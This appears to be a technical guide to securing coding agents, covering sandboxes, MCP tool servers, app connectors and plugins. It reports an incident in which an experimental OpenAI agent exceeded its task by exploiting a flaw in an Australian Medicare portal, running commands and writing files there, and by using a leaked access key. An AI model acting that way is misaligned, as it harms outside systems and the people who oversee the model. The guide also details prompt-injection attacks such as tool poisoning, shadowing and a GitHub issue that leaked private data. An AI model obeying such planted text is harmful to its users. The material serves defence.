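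OpenShell, made by the chip company NVIDIA, combines Landlock with a filter on the requests that programs make to the kernel. NVIDIA says its networking is default-deny, meaning that OpenShell blocks every outgoing connection the user's policy doesn't declare. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) includes a sample policy in which one rule lets the download program curl contact GitHub's API on a single port, using only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. The final rule denies every other program and destination.

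Limiting a network rule to a named program, such as curl, adds little protection because code that the agent writes can usually start that program itself. The limits on host and method matter more. OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates the sandbox but lets a security team change network rules while an agent is running. The team can add a missing package source without interrupting the work, but anyone who can edit the policy can also loosen it during a task.

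Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) points out that running an agent in a container or small virtual machine doesn't remove any credentials it holds. A newer feature of nono addresses this by giving each tool call its own narrow authority, instead of broad permissions that last the whole session.

In *External sandboxes for coding agents*, Willison (November 2026) released three prototypes that keep the harness outside the sandbox where commands run. They work with Claude Code, Codex and another agent called Pi. Every command runs in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. Because the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox, the commands' allowlist can leave out the model provider's service. That would close the particular route that the Cowork attack used.

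There are still few tests of such tools. In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reported testing four sandboxes (Claude Code's own, nono, and two that TNG had built) against six kinds of attack. The test project was a fake application with a file full of API keys. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, though TNG considered each better than no sandbox. TNG has an interest in two of the products, but the result is fairly credible because its own tools also failed. Six kinds of attack on one project are too few to rank the sandboxes.

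### The breach of a Medicare portal

All of these designs are meant mainly to stop data from leaving the agent's environment. But an agent that can reach outside systems can also harm them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website of Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance. No attacker was involved. The agent, an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, overreached and misused its tools.

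OpenAI had asked the agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to a company statement reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to the early morning of 19 June. The agent had just tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

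The agent had no account or password for the portal. OpenAI's security team told Services Australia that a flaw let the agent run commands on the server through the part of the portal that anyone can use to request reports. The agent ran commands, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server.

OpenAI has given conflicting accounts of whether the model also obtained credentials. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had. Its later public statement, as Gibson reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The later statement is probably more reliable because it followed more investigation. In both accounts, OpenAI says the model did not access individual patients' records.

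*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now supplies web pages from cached content. This implies that the agent had live internet access in June, but it doesn't establish which tool the agent used to send its requests.

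An allowlist might not have prevented the breach. The portal publishes the kind of statistics the task called for, so a sensible list could well have included it, and a proxy that checks hostnames would then have allowed every request. Cached pages would have prevented the breach, because a request that never reaches the live server cannot exploit a flaw there, but a cache may not hold tables that a site builds on demand.

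Related incidents show the limits of other remedies. At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. Keeping the user's credentials out of a sandbox does not stop an agent from using someone else's credentials that it finds on the internet. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents retrieved statistics through third-party browsing and download services. The statistics appear to have been public, but an agent could use such a service to reach sites that an allowlist blocks.

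OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach when it happened. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologizes for the unauthorized access and for how it handled the breach. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review.

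## What can an external tool server do, and how is it restricted?

An MCP server gives a coding agent tools that somebody else wrote. The agent's shell sandbox and network filter usually don't cover those tools, so the developer has to rely on the server's own code, approval of individual calls, and rules about which servers can run. The server also supplies text that the model reads, some of it before the agent calls any tool.

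### From connection to result

Suppose a developer has connected a weather server and asks the agent about New York, as in the example that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses. The exchange has five steps:

1. The developer adds the server to the harness's configuration, either as a command that starts a local program or as the web address of a remote service. The harness connects to it.
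2. The harness sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns the name and description of each tool and the inputs it accepts. Here the list contains `get_weather`, which takes a city name or zip code.
3. The harness puts this information into the model's context, alongside the user's request.
4. The model chooses `get_weather` and writes "New York" as the location. If the permission settings allow the call, the harness sends it to the server as a `tools/call` request.
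5. The server looks up the weather and returns a short text, 72°F and partly cloudy, which the harness adds to the context.

The server's text therefore reaches the model twice, as a description in step 3 and as a result in step 5. Data leaves in the arguments in step 4. Some harnesses shorten step 3. By default, for example, Claude Code gives the model the names of the available tools and lets it search for the ones it needs.

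On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released a new version that simplified the connection step. In earlier versions, the client and server exchanged opening messages and then kept a session. In the new version, each request includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. A harness can ask what a server supports before sending other requests, but it doesn't have to.

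Without sessions, a server that has to keep track of something between calls, such as an open database transaction, returns an identifier that the model passes back later. The project advises servers that require a login to check the caller's authority on every call, because knowing the identifier should not be enough to use it. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation. The harness then gets the answer from the user and repeats the call.

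### Local and remote servers

A local tool server is a program that the harness starts on the developer's machine, normally with the developer's full access. It can read SSH keys or change files without receiving a tool call, so a malicious server doesn't need to mislead the model. Approval prompts don't prevent this because they cover only the agent's calls.

Claude Code sends a local server the project's location and, on request, a list of the folders the user has opened to the agent. Anthropic recommends this list to developers whose servers limit their own file access. The list does not stop a server from opening other files, so any such limit depends entirely on the server's developer. The July release also deprecates this part of the protocol, called roots, though it will keep working for at least a year. Reliably confining a server requires one of the operating-system sandboxes described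 earlier.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines and cannot read the developer's disk. It receives the arguments that the agent sends, along with any token or sign-in for the service. Those arguments can contain anything in the model's context. For instance, a search of remote documentation might include a line of confidential code. An agent following hidden instructions could also open a file with its own tools and put the contents in an argument.

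A local server exposes the whole machine, but the developer can inspect the package and keep using one version. A remote server exposes less, but its operator can change the code at any time without the developer seeing it.

### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool's description. Invariant Labs, which develops security tools for agents, introduced the term in *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), with two demonstrations on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

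In one demonstration, researchers connected Cursor to a server with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read private files and pass their contents to the tool in an extra input. When the user asked for a sum, the agent sent the server an SSH key and the editor's MCP configuration file, which often holds credentials for other servers. Cursor showed a confirmation dialog for the call, but the dialog did not include the full inputs, so the user could not see the key.

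The other demonstration involved a trusted server that could send email and a malicious one with the same kind of addition tool. The addition tool's description contained false instructions for using the email tool. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. This attack, which Invariant Labs calls shadowing, did not require the agent to call the malicious tool.

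Refusing every call to a suspicious tool doesn't prevent shadowing while the tool's description remains in the context. A deny rule that names the tool works better because it should remove the description along with the tool. The developer can also disconnect the server for tasks that don't need it.

The demonstrations show only that the attacks are possible, because Invariant Labs did not measure how often either one succeeds and tested an editor and models from early 2025. The company recommends that harnesses show users the full tool descriptions. The Model Context Protocol project recommends showing users a tool's inputs before each call, to prevent data from leaking. Both measures depend on users reading what may be long technical text.

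### Definitions that change after approval

A server can replace a harmless tool description with a malicious one after the user has approved the server. Invariant Labs calls this a rug pull. The protocol lets a server's tool list change, which is useful when the server adds a feature or a user gains permissions. The server can notify connected harnesses of a change, and each harness then requests the new list. Unless the harness compares the new descriptions with the old ones, the model may receive text that the user never approved.

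The July 2026 version of the protocol forbids servers from varying the list between connections, although the list can still depend on the caller's permissions and change over time. This rule makes an honest server's list easier to save and compare, but an attacker can ignore it.

Invariant Labs proposes pinning, in which the harness stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved tool description and checks that the current description matches it before using the tool. Any change of wording, even a corrected typo, fails the check, so someone has to review each update. Pinning does not detect a change in what the tool does if the description stays the same.

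### A malicious package

The Postmark case involved that kind of change. Postmark delivers email for other companies' software, and an npm package called postmark-mcp let agents send mail through it. According to the security company Koi, the package worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's developer controlled. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

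Postmark had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own server on npm. Koi reports that the attacker copied the code from Postmark's official repository and published it under the same name. Developers could have noticed that Postmark's documentation did not list the package, but the package's author used a real name and had a profile full of legitimate projects.

An approval prompt would not have revealed the theft, because the agent requested an ordinary email and the server added the extra recipient after receiving the call. Limiting the server's network access to Postmark's service might not have helped, since the copy was part of the same email. Staying on an earlier version would have prevented the theft, but a launch command that names a package without a version can fetch the publisher's latest release.

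The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week. Assuming a fifth were in active use, it estimates that about 300 organizations were sending the attacker 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT puts the total at just over 1,643 downloads, little more than one week at Koi's rate. Download counts also include automated downloads and repeat installations, so Koi's estimate is largely a guess.

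The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed. Koi and Postmark both told users to uninstall it and replace any credentials they had sent by email.

### Hostile text from an honest server

A server with no malicious code can still deliver an attacker's instructions. For example, an issue tracker or chat server returns whatever people post. The GitHub attack described earlier, in which a public issue could expose private repositories, used an official server that worked as designed.

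Reviewing the server's code or pinning its tool descriptions doesn't stop malicious instructions that arrive in the data the server returns. The MCP project advises harnesses to check results before passing them to the model, but these checks can miss such instructions, so the agent's other access still needs limits.

### Three configuration flaws

An entry for a local server contains a command that the harness runs, so anyone who can write or change an entry may be able to run code on the developer's machine. In 2025, researchers reported three flaws in which a coding tool ran such commands too readily.

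*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), a flaw in the Cursor editor. Cursor started a new tool server as soon as an entry for it appeared in the configuration file. When the agent suggested an edit to that file, Cursor wrote the edit to disk before the user responded, so rejecting it did not prevent the server from starting. In Abu's demonstration, a message in a public Slack channel reached the agent through an ordinary Slack server and led it to add an entry. An attacker could use such an entry to run commands on the developer's machine.

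The official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), attributes the flaw to Cursor's approval rules. The agent needed approval to edit an existing hidden file, such as the MCP configuration file, but not to create a new one. Cursor fixed this in version 1.3 according to Abu, or 1.3.9 according to the official record, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum.

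MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), which also affected Cursor, exploited an approval the user had already given. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied its approval of a project's server to the name of the server's configuration entry. Someone with write access to a shared repository could change the command under an approved name, and the new command would run on teammates' machines each time they opened the project. Since version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, Cursor has required fresh approval for any change to an entry, even an added space. The approval still covers only the entry, so if the command starts a script stored in the repository, someone can change the script without triggering a new approval.

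Codex's command-line tool did not ask for approval before starting servers listed in a project. Mill and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI* that a repository could redirect Codex to a configuration folder inside the repository. Codex treated that folder as the user's own configuration and started the servers listed there, so a developer who ran Codex in a malicious project also ran the attacker's commands. OpenAI's fix, from 20 August 2025, stops a project's environment file from silently moving the configuration folder into the project.

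The sources differ on which Codex version is safe. Mill and Vanunu tested the fix in version 0.23.0 and found it effective, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, lists 0.23.0 as affected. The test is more direct evidence, and a later version is safe by either account. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64109* (2025) describes a similar flaw in the beta of Cursor's command-line tool, which ran a cloned project's server commands without warning until a fix in September 2025.

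According to Anthropic, a cloned repository can list servers, but Claude Code ignores any approvals stored in the repository until the user has accepted a dialog that marks the folder as trusted. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code still applied approvals from one kind of local settings file in folders the user had never trusted. Visual Studio Code and Cursor both show a consent dialog for one-click installation of local servers. A proposal to the Model Context Protocol project sets out security requirements for every client that offers such installation.

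### Matching a rule to the right server

Companies can list the servers that their developers may or may not run. Identifying servers by name is risky in these lists, as it was in MCPoison. Anthropic warns that a rule based on a server's name in Claude Code is "not a security control", because the user chooses the name. A developer can call any server `github`. Rules that must be enforced should match the server's command or URL instead.

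The table compares the forms of rule, as of May 2026 for Codex and around version 2.1.305 for Claude Code.

| Rule | What the harness compares | What can still change without breaking the match |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, `serverName` | The user's label | Everything about the server |
| Claude Code, `serverCommand` | The command and all its arguments, in order | Environment variables, and the contents of the program |
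| Claude Code, `serverUrl` | The web address, which can include wildcards | The code that the operator runs at that address |
| Codex, `mcp_servers` | The name, and also the command or URL | The contents of the program, or the code at the address |

Some environment variables change which code a program loads when it starts, so an approved command could run unapproved code if the user or an attacker sets the right variable. Anthropic's solution is for administrators to define the server themselves, including its environment variables, in a managed file.

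Exact matching also lets a company restrict a package to one version. If the approved arguments include the version number, a newer release does not match, and Claude Code will not load it until an administrator updates the rule. An allowlist entry for postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have blocked version 1.0.16.

A URL deny rule for `https://staging.example.com/*` covers only port 443, the standard port for secure web traffic, so a server on port 8443 of the same host still loads. Adding `:*` after the hostname covers every port. A server that matches both the allowlist and the denylist is blocked. Once an allowlist contains at least one URL rule, every remote server has to match a URL rule, and matching an allowed label is no longer enough.

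For Codex, OpenAI's *Managed configuration* requires a server's name and identity to match the same approved entry. The identity is the command for a local server or the URL for a remote one. A server that matches only the name or only the identity fails the check. OpenAI's example for a local server lists a command without arguments. Administrators should therefore be careful about approving a general launcher such as `npx`, which can start almost any npm package.

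Tool names are also unreliable identifiers. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and the name a server reports for itself may not be unique. The MCP project recommends that harnesses distinguish such tools, for example by adding their own server identifier to each tool's name.

### More access than a task needs

An approved server often has more access than the task requires. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, a 2025 paper, analyses the code of 2,562 MCP applications and finds that 1,438 (about 56%) use network functions and 1,237 (about 48%) use system resources. Less popular servers often contained a disproportionate share of high-risk operations. These figures are evidence that the code has broad access, but they do not measure how much of that access is excessive, since a server for a web service, for example, has to use the network.

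AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks, gives agents more tools than a typical task uses. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) reports that each of AgentDojo's four settings offers 11 to 28 tools, while runs are only three to five calls long, so a typical task uses at most five tools. The gap is larger for the GitHub server discussed earlier, which offers about 40 tools for a summary that needs two.

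A developer or company can remove the surplus in several places:

- In the harness, a Claude Code deny rule can name a single tool or a whole server.
- Some servers have a read-only mode. About 17% of users turn on the one in GitHub's server.
- A server can list only the tools that the user's credential permits, so a narrower token can shorten the list as well as block the calls.
- Since the July 2026 release, requests to remote servers carry the tool's name in a header. A company's network gateway can use it to refuse certain tools without reading the rest of the request.

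A deny rule is the easiest of these to apply, and it works even if the server provides false information. A token with narrower permissions still restricts the agent when it uses that token outside the server, such as in a shell command.

Shavit tested a stricter approach that creates a new tool allowlist for each task. Before the agent reads any outside text, a language model writes a plan of the tools the user's request should need, and ordinary code then checks every call against the plan. In one example, the user asks who is coming to a networking event, and the event's description contains planted instructions to send an email. The plan includes only calendar and contact lookups, so the check blocks the email.

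The full system reduced the success rate of recorded attacks against an older agent from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it also flagged at least one call in 40% of harmless tasks. The allowlist provided most of the protection. Rules about the order of calls caused the most false alarms.

Shavit reduced the false alarms by exempting some tools from the check. Of AgentDojo's 69 tools, 44 only read the user's own data, and exempting them did not let more attacks reach a harmful step. When the ordering rules were also removed, 4.3% of attacks succeeded and the system flagged 27.6% of harmless tasks. In a simpler defence, a language model filters the tools before the task begins. This let 6.5% of attacks succeed and did not reduce the agent's usefulness.

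These results come from replaying records, which assumes that an agent gives up after a blocked call instead of trying another route. When Shavit tried the attacks on a current agent, none succeeded even without a defence, so the benefit for newer models is unknown. The system also depends on the tool descriptions being trustworthy. A poisoned description could influence the plan itself, so the method offers no assurance against a malicious server.

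### Labels that servers declare about themselves

Servers can attach labels to their tools, which the protocol calls annotations. A harness can use them to decide when to ask the user for approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four labels that answer yes-or-no questions:

| Label | Meaning | Assumed if missing | What a harness might do |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No | Skip the approval prompt if yes |
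| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | Show a warning if yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | Yes | Examine the output for hostile text if yes |

Approval is more useful when a server labels its tools accurately. For example, if a file server labels one tool as listing files and another as deleting them, the harness can run the first without asking and hold the second for confirmation, which reduces approval fatigue.

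A dishonest developer can label a deleting tool as read-only. Because the harness uses the label to decide whether to prompt the user, it then skips the prompt that should have served as a safeguard. The MCP project therefore requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a label it can't trust.

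A harness can safely accept a label that would increase caution from any server, since a false one only causes an unnecessary prompt. It can safely accept a label that would reduce caution only if it has some other reason to trust the server, such as a company running the server itself. Most harnesses do not make this distinction. According to the project, they generally trust a server's labels because a user installed it. A harness that does this would have trusted any labels from postmark-mcp once a user installed it.

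Many servers provide no labels, and harnesses differ in how strictly they apply the cautious assumptions in the table. Even a truthful read-only label does not mean that a tool is harmless. A tool that fetches web pages changes nothing, but it can bring in hostile text and leak a secret in the address it requests. In Shavit's tests, more attacks got through when the one web-fetching tool was exempt from the check, but not when the 44 tools that read the user's own data were exempt. A harness that approves read-only tools automatically should therefore also look at `openWorldHint`.

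The tools in a session can also combine to form a lethal trifecta, which the label on any single tool can't show. In March 2026, the project listed five proposals for new or related labels, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Some of the proposals would help a harness detect the combination. The project still advises companies to use network controls or a sandbox wherever they need a guarantee.

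According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex's command-line tool uses the labels when deciding whether to ask for approval. Vaughan argues that the real protection comes from Codex's sandbox and command rules, which is true of the commands Codex runs itself. But the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers. A false label on one of these tools can remove the approval prompt, leaving no other protection unless the user has confined the server separately.

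## Why do app connectors need their own gate?

An app connector gets its authority from the user's online account, so the limits already described for shell commands and local servers do not restrict it. Many connectors use MCP. Anthropic says, for example, that the connectors in its directory use the same MCP infrastructure as Claude Code.

### What signing in grants

OpenAI calls its connectors apps, and they work in both ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes how a user connects one through OAuth, a standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another:

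1. In a company workspace, an administrator first makes the app available.
2. The user signs in to the outside service directly, so ChatGPT never sees the password.
3. The service shows which scopes the app is requesting. A scope is a category of permission, such as reading files or reading a calendar.
4. If the user agrees, the service issues a token, a credential that lets OpenAI's systems act in the account within those scopes.

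OpenAI stores an encrypted refresh token and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens for individual calls. The model never receives these tokens, which makes them much harder to steal through prompt injection, but a misled model can still make calls that use them.

A connector normally has the same access as the person who connected it, so Claude can't use it to open a file that person can't open. But an employee's account usually reaches far more than a coding task needs, so this limit does little to restrict the agent. Anthropic adds that a custom connector with a shared credential can reach whatever that credential can. An employee could then see records through the connector that they couldn't open in the service itself.

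A connector can also appear in a session where the user never intended to use it. According to Anthropic's *When to use desktop and web connectors*, once a user connects a remote connector, it works across all Claude products, including Claude Code. Someone who connects Slack to get summaries on a phone may therefore also give a coding agent access to Slack.

### How a public issue exposed private repositories

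Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the GitHub attack mentioned earlier, which relies entirely on an account's legitimate access. The researchers used Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, with GitHub's official MCP server connected to a test account. The account had a public repository containing a simple Pacman game, and several private repositories containing personal information. The attack had four steps:

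1. An attacker files an issue in the public repository, as any GitHub user can. Its text includes instructions for an agent.
2. The owner asks the agent to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The agent reads the attacker's issue, follows the instructions and retrieves data from the private repositories.
4. The agent opens a pull request in the public repository that contains the private data, where anyone can read it.

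The pull request revealed details of the private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* attributes the exposure to the agent's use of the owner's account, not to a bug in the server.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped the attack. However, Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking individual actions. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it used one model from May 2025 and did not measure a success rate, so it does not show how often the attack would work on a current model. Invariant Labs also sells a product that it recommends as a remedy.

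Any one of three restrictions would have prevented the leak:

| Restriction | Where the attack stops | What the user gives up | What the hostile text could still cause |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A token limited to the public repository | Step 3, because GitHub refuses access to the private repositories | Work on other repositories, unless the user supplies another token | Unwanted changes to the public repository |
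| No write access | Step 4, because the agent cannot open a pull request | Letting the agent propose changes or post comments | A leak through another exit, such as the shell or a second connector |
| No mixing of public and private repositories in one session | Step 3, because the session has already used a public repository | Tasks that involve both kinds of repository | Unwanted changes to the public repository |

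The limited token suits this request best. The owner asked about only one repository, so they would have lost nothing, and GitHub would have enforced the limit whichever program used the token. Read-only access would also have been enough for the request, but the private data would still have entered the agent's context.

Invariant Labs argues that token permissions are often too rigid and recommends checking calls as the agent works. Its sample rule is stricter than the third restriction in the table. Once the agent has used one repository, the rule blocks calls that name any other repository, so the user doesn't have to prepare a token for each task.

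The rule compares the repository names in tool calls, so it would not cover a shell command that uses the same account. A search tool that takes no repository name would need its own rule. Separating only public from private repositories would be less disruptive, but data could still pass between private repositories that have different readers.

### GitHub's later protections

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server alone. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) announced several measures that make the attack harder, including a lockdown mode for public repositories. In this mode, GitHub shows the agent only issues, comments and other items from users who can push code to the repository. This would have kept the attacker's issue from reaching the agent, but it also blocks genuine bug reports from outsiders, which are often the reason to read a public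 project's issues.

Lockdown mode has also had its own flaw. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* describes a 2026 case in which a server process handling requests from several users ran every lockdown check with the first user's credentials, so the result could depend on the wrong person's access.

GitHub also lets users of its remote server enable individual tools. Its example enables only one tool for reading files and one for reading issues, so the agent has no tool for opening a pull request. GitHub's push protection, which is on by default for public repositories, blocks tokens, keys and similar secrets from agents' responses and actions. It probably would not have stopped this leak, since a salary and a plan to move abroad are not credentials.

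### Narrower permissions and separate accounts

GitHub advises granting the minimum scopes to access tokens used with its server, using separate tokens for different projects, and replacing tokens regularly. A developer using Codex can choose which scopes to request when signing in to an MCP server, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*.

Scopes can be too coarse for a particular task, because permission to read files may cover every file in the account. OpenAI also lets enterprise administrators restrict the inputs to an app's actions. For example, they can allow email only to the company's domain, or a GitHub action only on the organization's repositories. A GitHub rule that checked only the owner's name would not have stopped the attack on the Pacman project, because the public and private repositories had the same owner. The rule would have had to limit the action to the one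 repository the task needed.

Read-only access is more reliable when the token enforces it, because the read-only mode of GitHub's server doesn't stop a shell command from using a token that permits writing.

An app's access can also grow after an administrator approves it. In OpenAI's controls, enabling all read and write actions for an app also selects a setting that automatically enables actions added later. Administrators can instead keep new actions off until someone reviews them, which is safer for an app that can change important records.

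Giving the agent its own account restricts more than a single connector. If the agent's GitHub account can access only one repository, that limit applies to every connector, key and browser session that uses the account. The company can also use the service's logs to tell the agent's actions from the developer's, which it can't do when both share an account. However, the company has to maintain another account, and the separation fails if the agent can also use the developer's credentials.

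Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but they do little against a misled agent. The GitHub attack happened while the agent handled a single request, so a token that lasted only that long would have been enough. A stolen refresh token is more serious than a stolen access token because a thief may be able to exchange it for new access tokens until someone revokes it.

### Approvals for each linked account

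A developer may have two accounts on the same service, one for production and one for testing. If both share one approval setting, either the developer gets needless prompts for the test account or the production account has too little protection.

ChatGPT can treat the two differently. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings as of August 2026:

- **Always ask:** ChatGPT asks before reading or changing anything.
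- **Allow read actions:** it reads without asking but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions:** it approves low-risk actions automatically, while riskier ones may need confirmation or be refused.
- **Allow all actions:** it performs every supported action without asking.

A setting for one connected account does not affect another account on the same app. The standard selectors for a whole user account or workspace do not include "Allow all actions", but it may be available for a particular app or connected account. OpenAI stated in its June whitepaper that ChatGPT requires confirmation for external write actions. The August settings include options that let some or all of these actions proceed without confirmation, so users should not rely on the earlier statement.

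It is less clear whether Codex offers approvals for each account. OpenAI's April 2026 configuration reference documents settings for each app and each tool. A developer can turn an app off, block tools labelled as destructive, or choose how approval works for one tool. OpenAI's sample configuration from September, *示例配置*, has the same two levels and no setting for individual accounts.

*Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a test release on 1 September 2026 added approval settings for individual linked accounts. An account's setting overrides the app's, but tool settings and company policy still take priority. An app can also require each call to identify the account. Codex then rejects calls that don't, so an action meant for a test account cannot silently reach production.

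OpenAI's own documents neither confirm the feature nor rule it out, because the April reference is older than the test release and the September sample covers only the main settings. However, Vaughan's example uses approval values, such as `on-request`, that OpenAI does not list for app tools, so developers should not copy it. Until OpenAI documents the feature, developers can apply the stricter setting to the whole app or connect only the test account.

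Approval settings control when the agent asks for permission, but they don't remove its access. The token remains valid after a user switches to "Always ask", and the user has to disconnect the account to end the access. Restrictions on an app's live actions may also not cover information that ChatGPT has already synced from the service.

### Why rules for local servers can miss connectors

A company may try to control every MCP connection in Claude Code by putting one file, `managed-mcp.json`, on its developers' machines. The file lists the only servers Claude Code may load. Its effect on connectors depends on how they reach the session. The table shows Anthropic's description from November 2026.

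| Type of session | How connectors reach it | Effect of `managed-mcp.json` |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal | Claude Code fetches them from claude.ai | Blocks them unless an administrator sets `allowAllClaudeAiMcps` to true |
| Cloud session on a host with the file, such as a company's own machine | The cloud host passes them to Claude Code at startup | Blocks them regardless of that setting |
| Local or SSH session in the desktop app | The desktop app delivers them within its own process | None |

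The organization's settings on claude.ai govern connectors in the desktop app, both for sessions on the user's computer and for those on another machine over SSH. Suppose an administrator deploys an empty managed file, runs `claude mcp list` in a terminal, sees no servers, and concludes that connectors are off. A developer could still use Slack in the desktop app on the same laptop.

Claude Code's server denylist does not close this gap, because Claude Code skips its list checks for servers that the desktop app registers within its own process. Where the denylist applies to connectors, rules should again match the URL instead of the name, here because claude.ai supplies the name and can change it.

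When the managed file blocks a connector in a cloud session, the user sees no notice of it in the session. A developer may think the connector is broken and replace it by copying an API key into the project.

OpenAI's controls are similarly divided. The controls for custom MCP connectors in ChatGPT do not directly govern Codex in the terminal or a code editor, and OpenAI advises companies to manage the two separately.

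### Connectors compared with copied keys

Instead of using a connector, a developer can create an API key or access token on the service's website and copy it into a configuration file or environment variable. In the instructions for its server, GitHub warns developers to keep the file that holds the token out of the repository, and notes that some applications require the token in the configuration file itself. If the agent's shell can read the key, any command can use it without triggering an approval for the connector. Anthropic warns administrators not to put keys in `managed-mcp.json`, because every user of the machine can read that file.

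A connector keeps the token away from the project and the shell, and it gives a company more control. When an administrator turns off an OpenAI app for the workspace, OpenAI normally revokes and deletes the stored credentials. Deleting a user has the same effect. If 50 developers had copied keys instead, the company would have to find and cancel each key. A company that has claimed its email domain with OpenAI can also prevent employees from connecting its systems to personal ChatGPT accounts.

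OpenAI's compliance logs record the user and app involved in a call, what ChatGPT sent and what the app returned. OpenAI aims to make 99% of events available within 30 minutes and keeps the log files for 30 days, so a company that needs a longer history has to download them. These records can help investigators work out what an agent disclosed, but they may arrive too late to prevent the disclosure. In the GitHub case, the private information became public as soon as the agent opened the pull request.

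The GitHub attack did not expose the token, and it would work just as well through a connector with the same permissions. A copied key that can read only one public repository is safer against that attack than a connector that can read and write everywhere. A connector with equally narrow permissions would be better still, if the service offers them.

Connectors also concentrate risk, because one company holds tokens for many customers' accounts. Users of a custom connector must also trust its operator. OpenAI does not vet these connectors and advises customers to treat any data sent to one as shared externally.

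When a user removes a remote server from Claude Code, the program deletes the server's stored tokens but does not revoke them at the service that issued them, so a copied token could keep working until it expires. Running `claude mcp logout` before removing the server revokes the tokens if the service supports revocation, but it cannot recall data that the agent has already posted.

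## What does a plugin bring with it?

A single plugin can add instructions for the model, tool servers, sign-ins to online services, and programs that start on their own. Claude Code installs and enables all of these as one unit, so a developer who wanted only a code-review checklist may also get a background process.

### The parts of one plugin

Anthropic's *Plugins reference* gives the full layout of an example plugin called `enterprise-plugin`. The table lists the parts that affect what an agent can reach, as of September 2026.

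| Part | What it adds | What starts it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Skills | Written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts | The user or the model |
| Agents | Helper agents with their own instructions | The user or the model |
| Executables in `bin/` | Programs that the agent's shell can run by name | A shell command |
| Hooks | Scripts, web requests or other actions tied to events | The event, such as a file edit |
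| MCP servers | Tools from a local program or a remote service | Claude Code, once the plugin is enabled |
| Language servers | Error reports and navigation for code | Claude Code |
| Monitors | Background commands that report to the model | Claude Code, by default at the start of a session |

The last four parts start without a decision by the model, although a server's tools run only when the model calls them. Hooks can respond to 33 kinds of event, including each user prompt and each completed tool call. In one of Anthropic's examples, a hook runs a formatting script after every edit. A hook can also send the details of an event to a web address, so a malicious hook could send the developer's prompts to an outsider without making a tool call that a permission rule could block.

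A monitor runs a shell command outside the sandbox for the whole session and passes each line of output to the model. One of Anthropic's examples watches an application's error log. If a stranger can get text into that log, perhaps by sending the application a malformed request, the text reaches the model even though the agent never opened the file. Disabling the plugin doesn't affect a monitor that is already running, so the user has to end the session to stop it.

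Even a skill can include shell commands alongside its text, and Claude Code runs those commands itself. A plugin that comes as an npm package can run code before the developer has used it, because Claude Code downloads the package with npm's installation scripts turned on. Claude Code turns those scripts off when it installs the other Node.js packages that a plugin needs.

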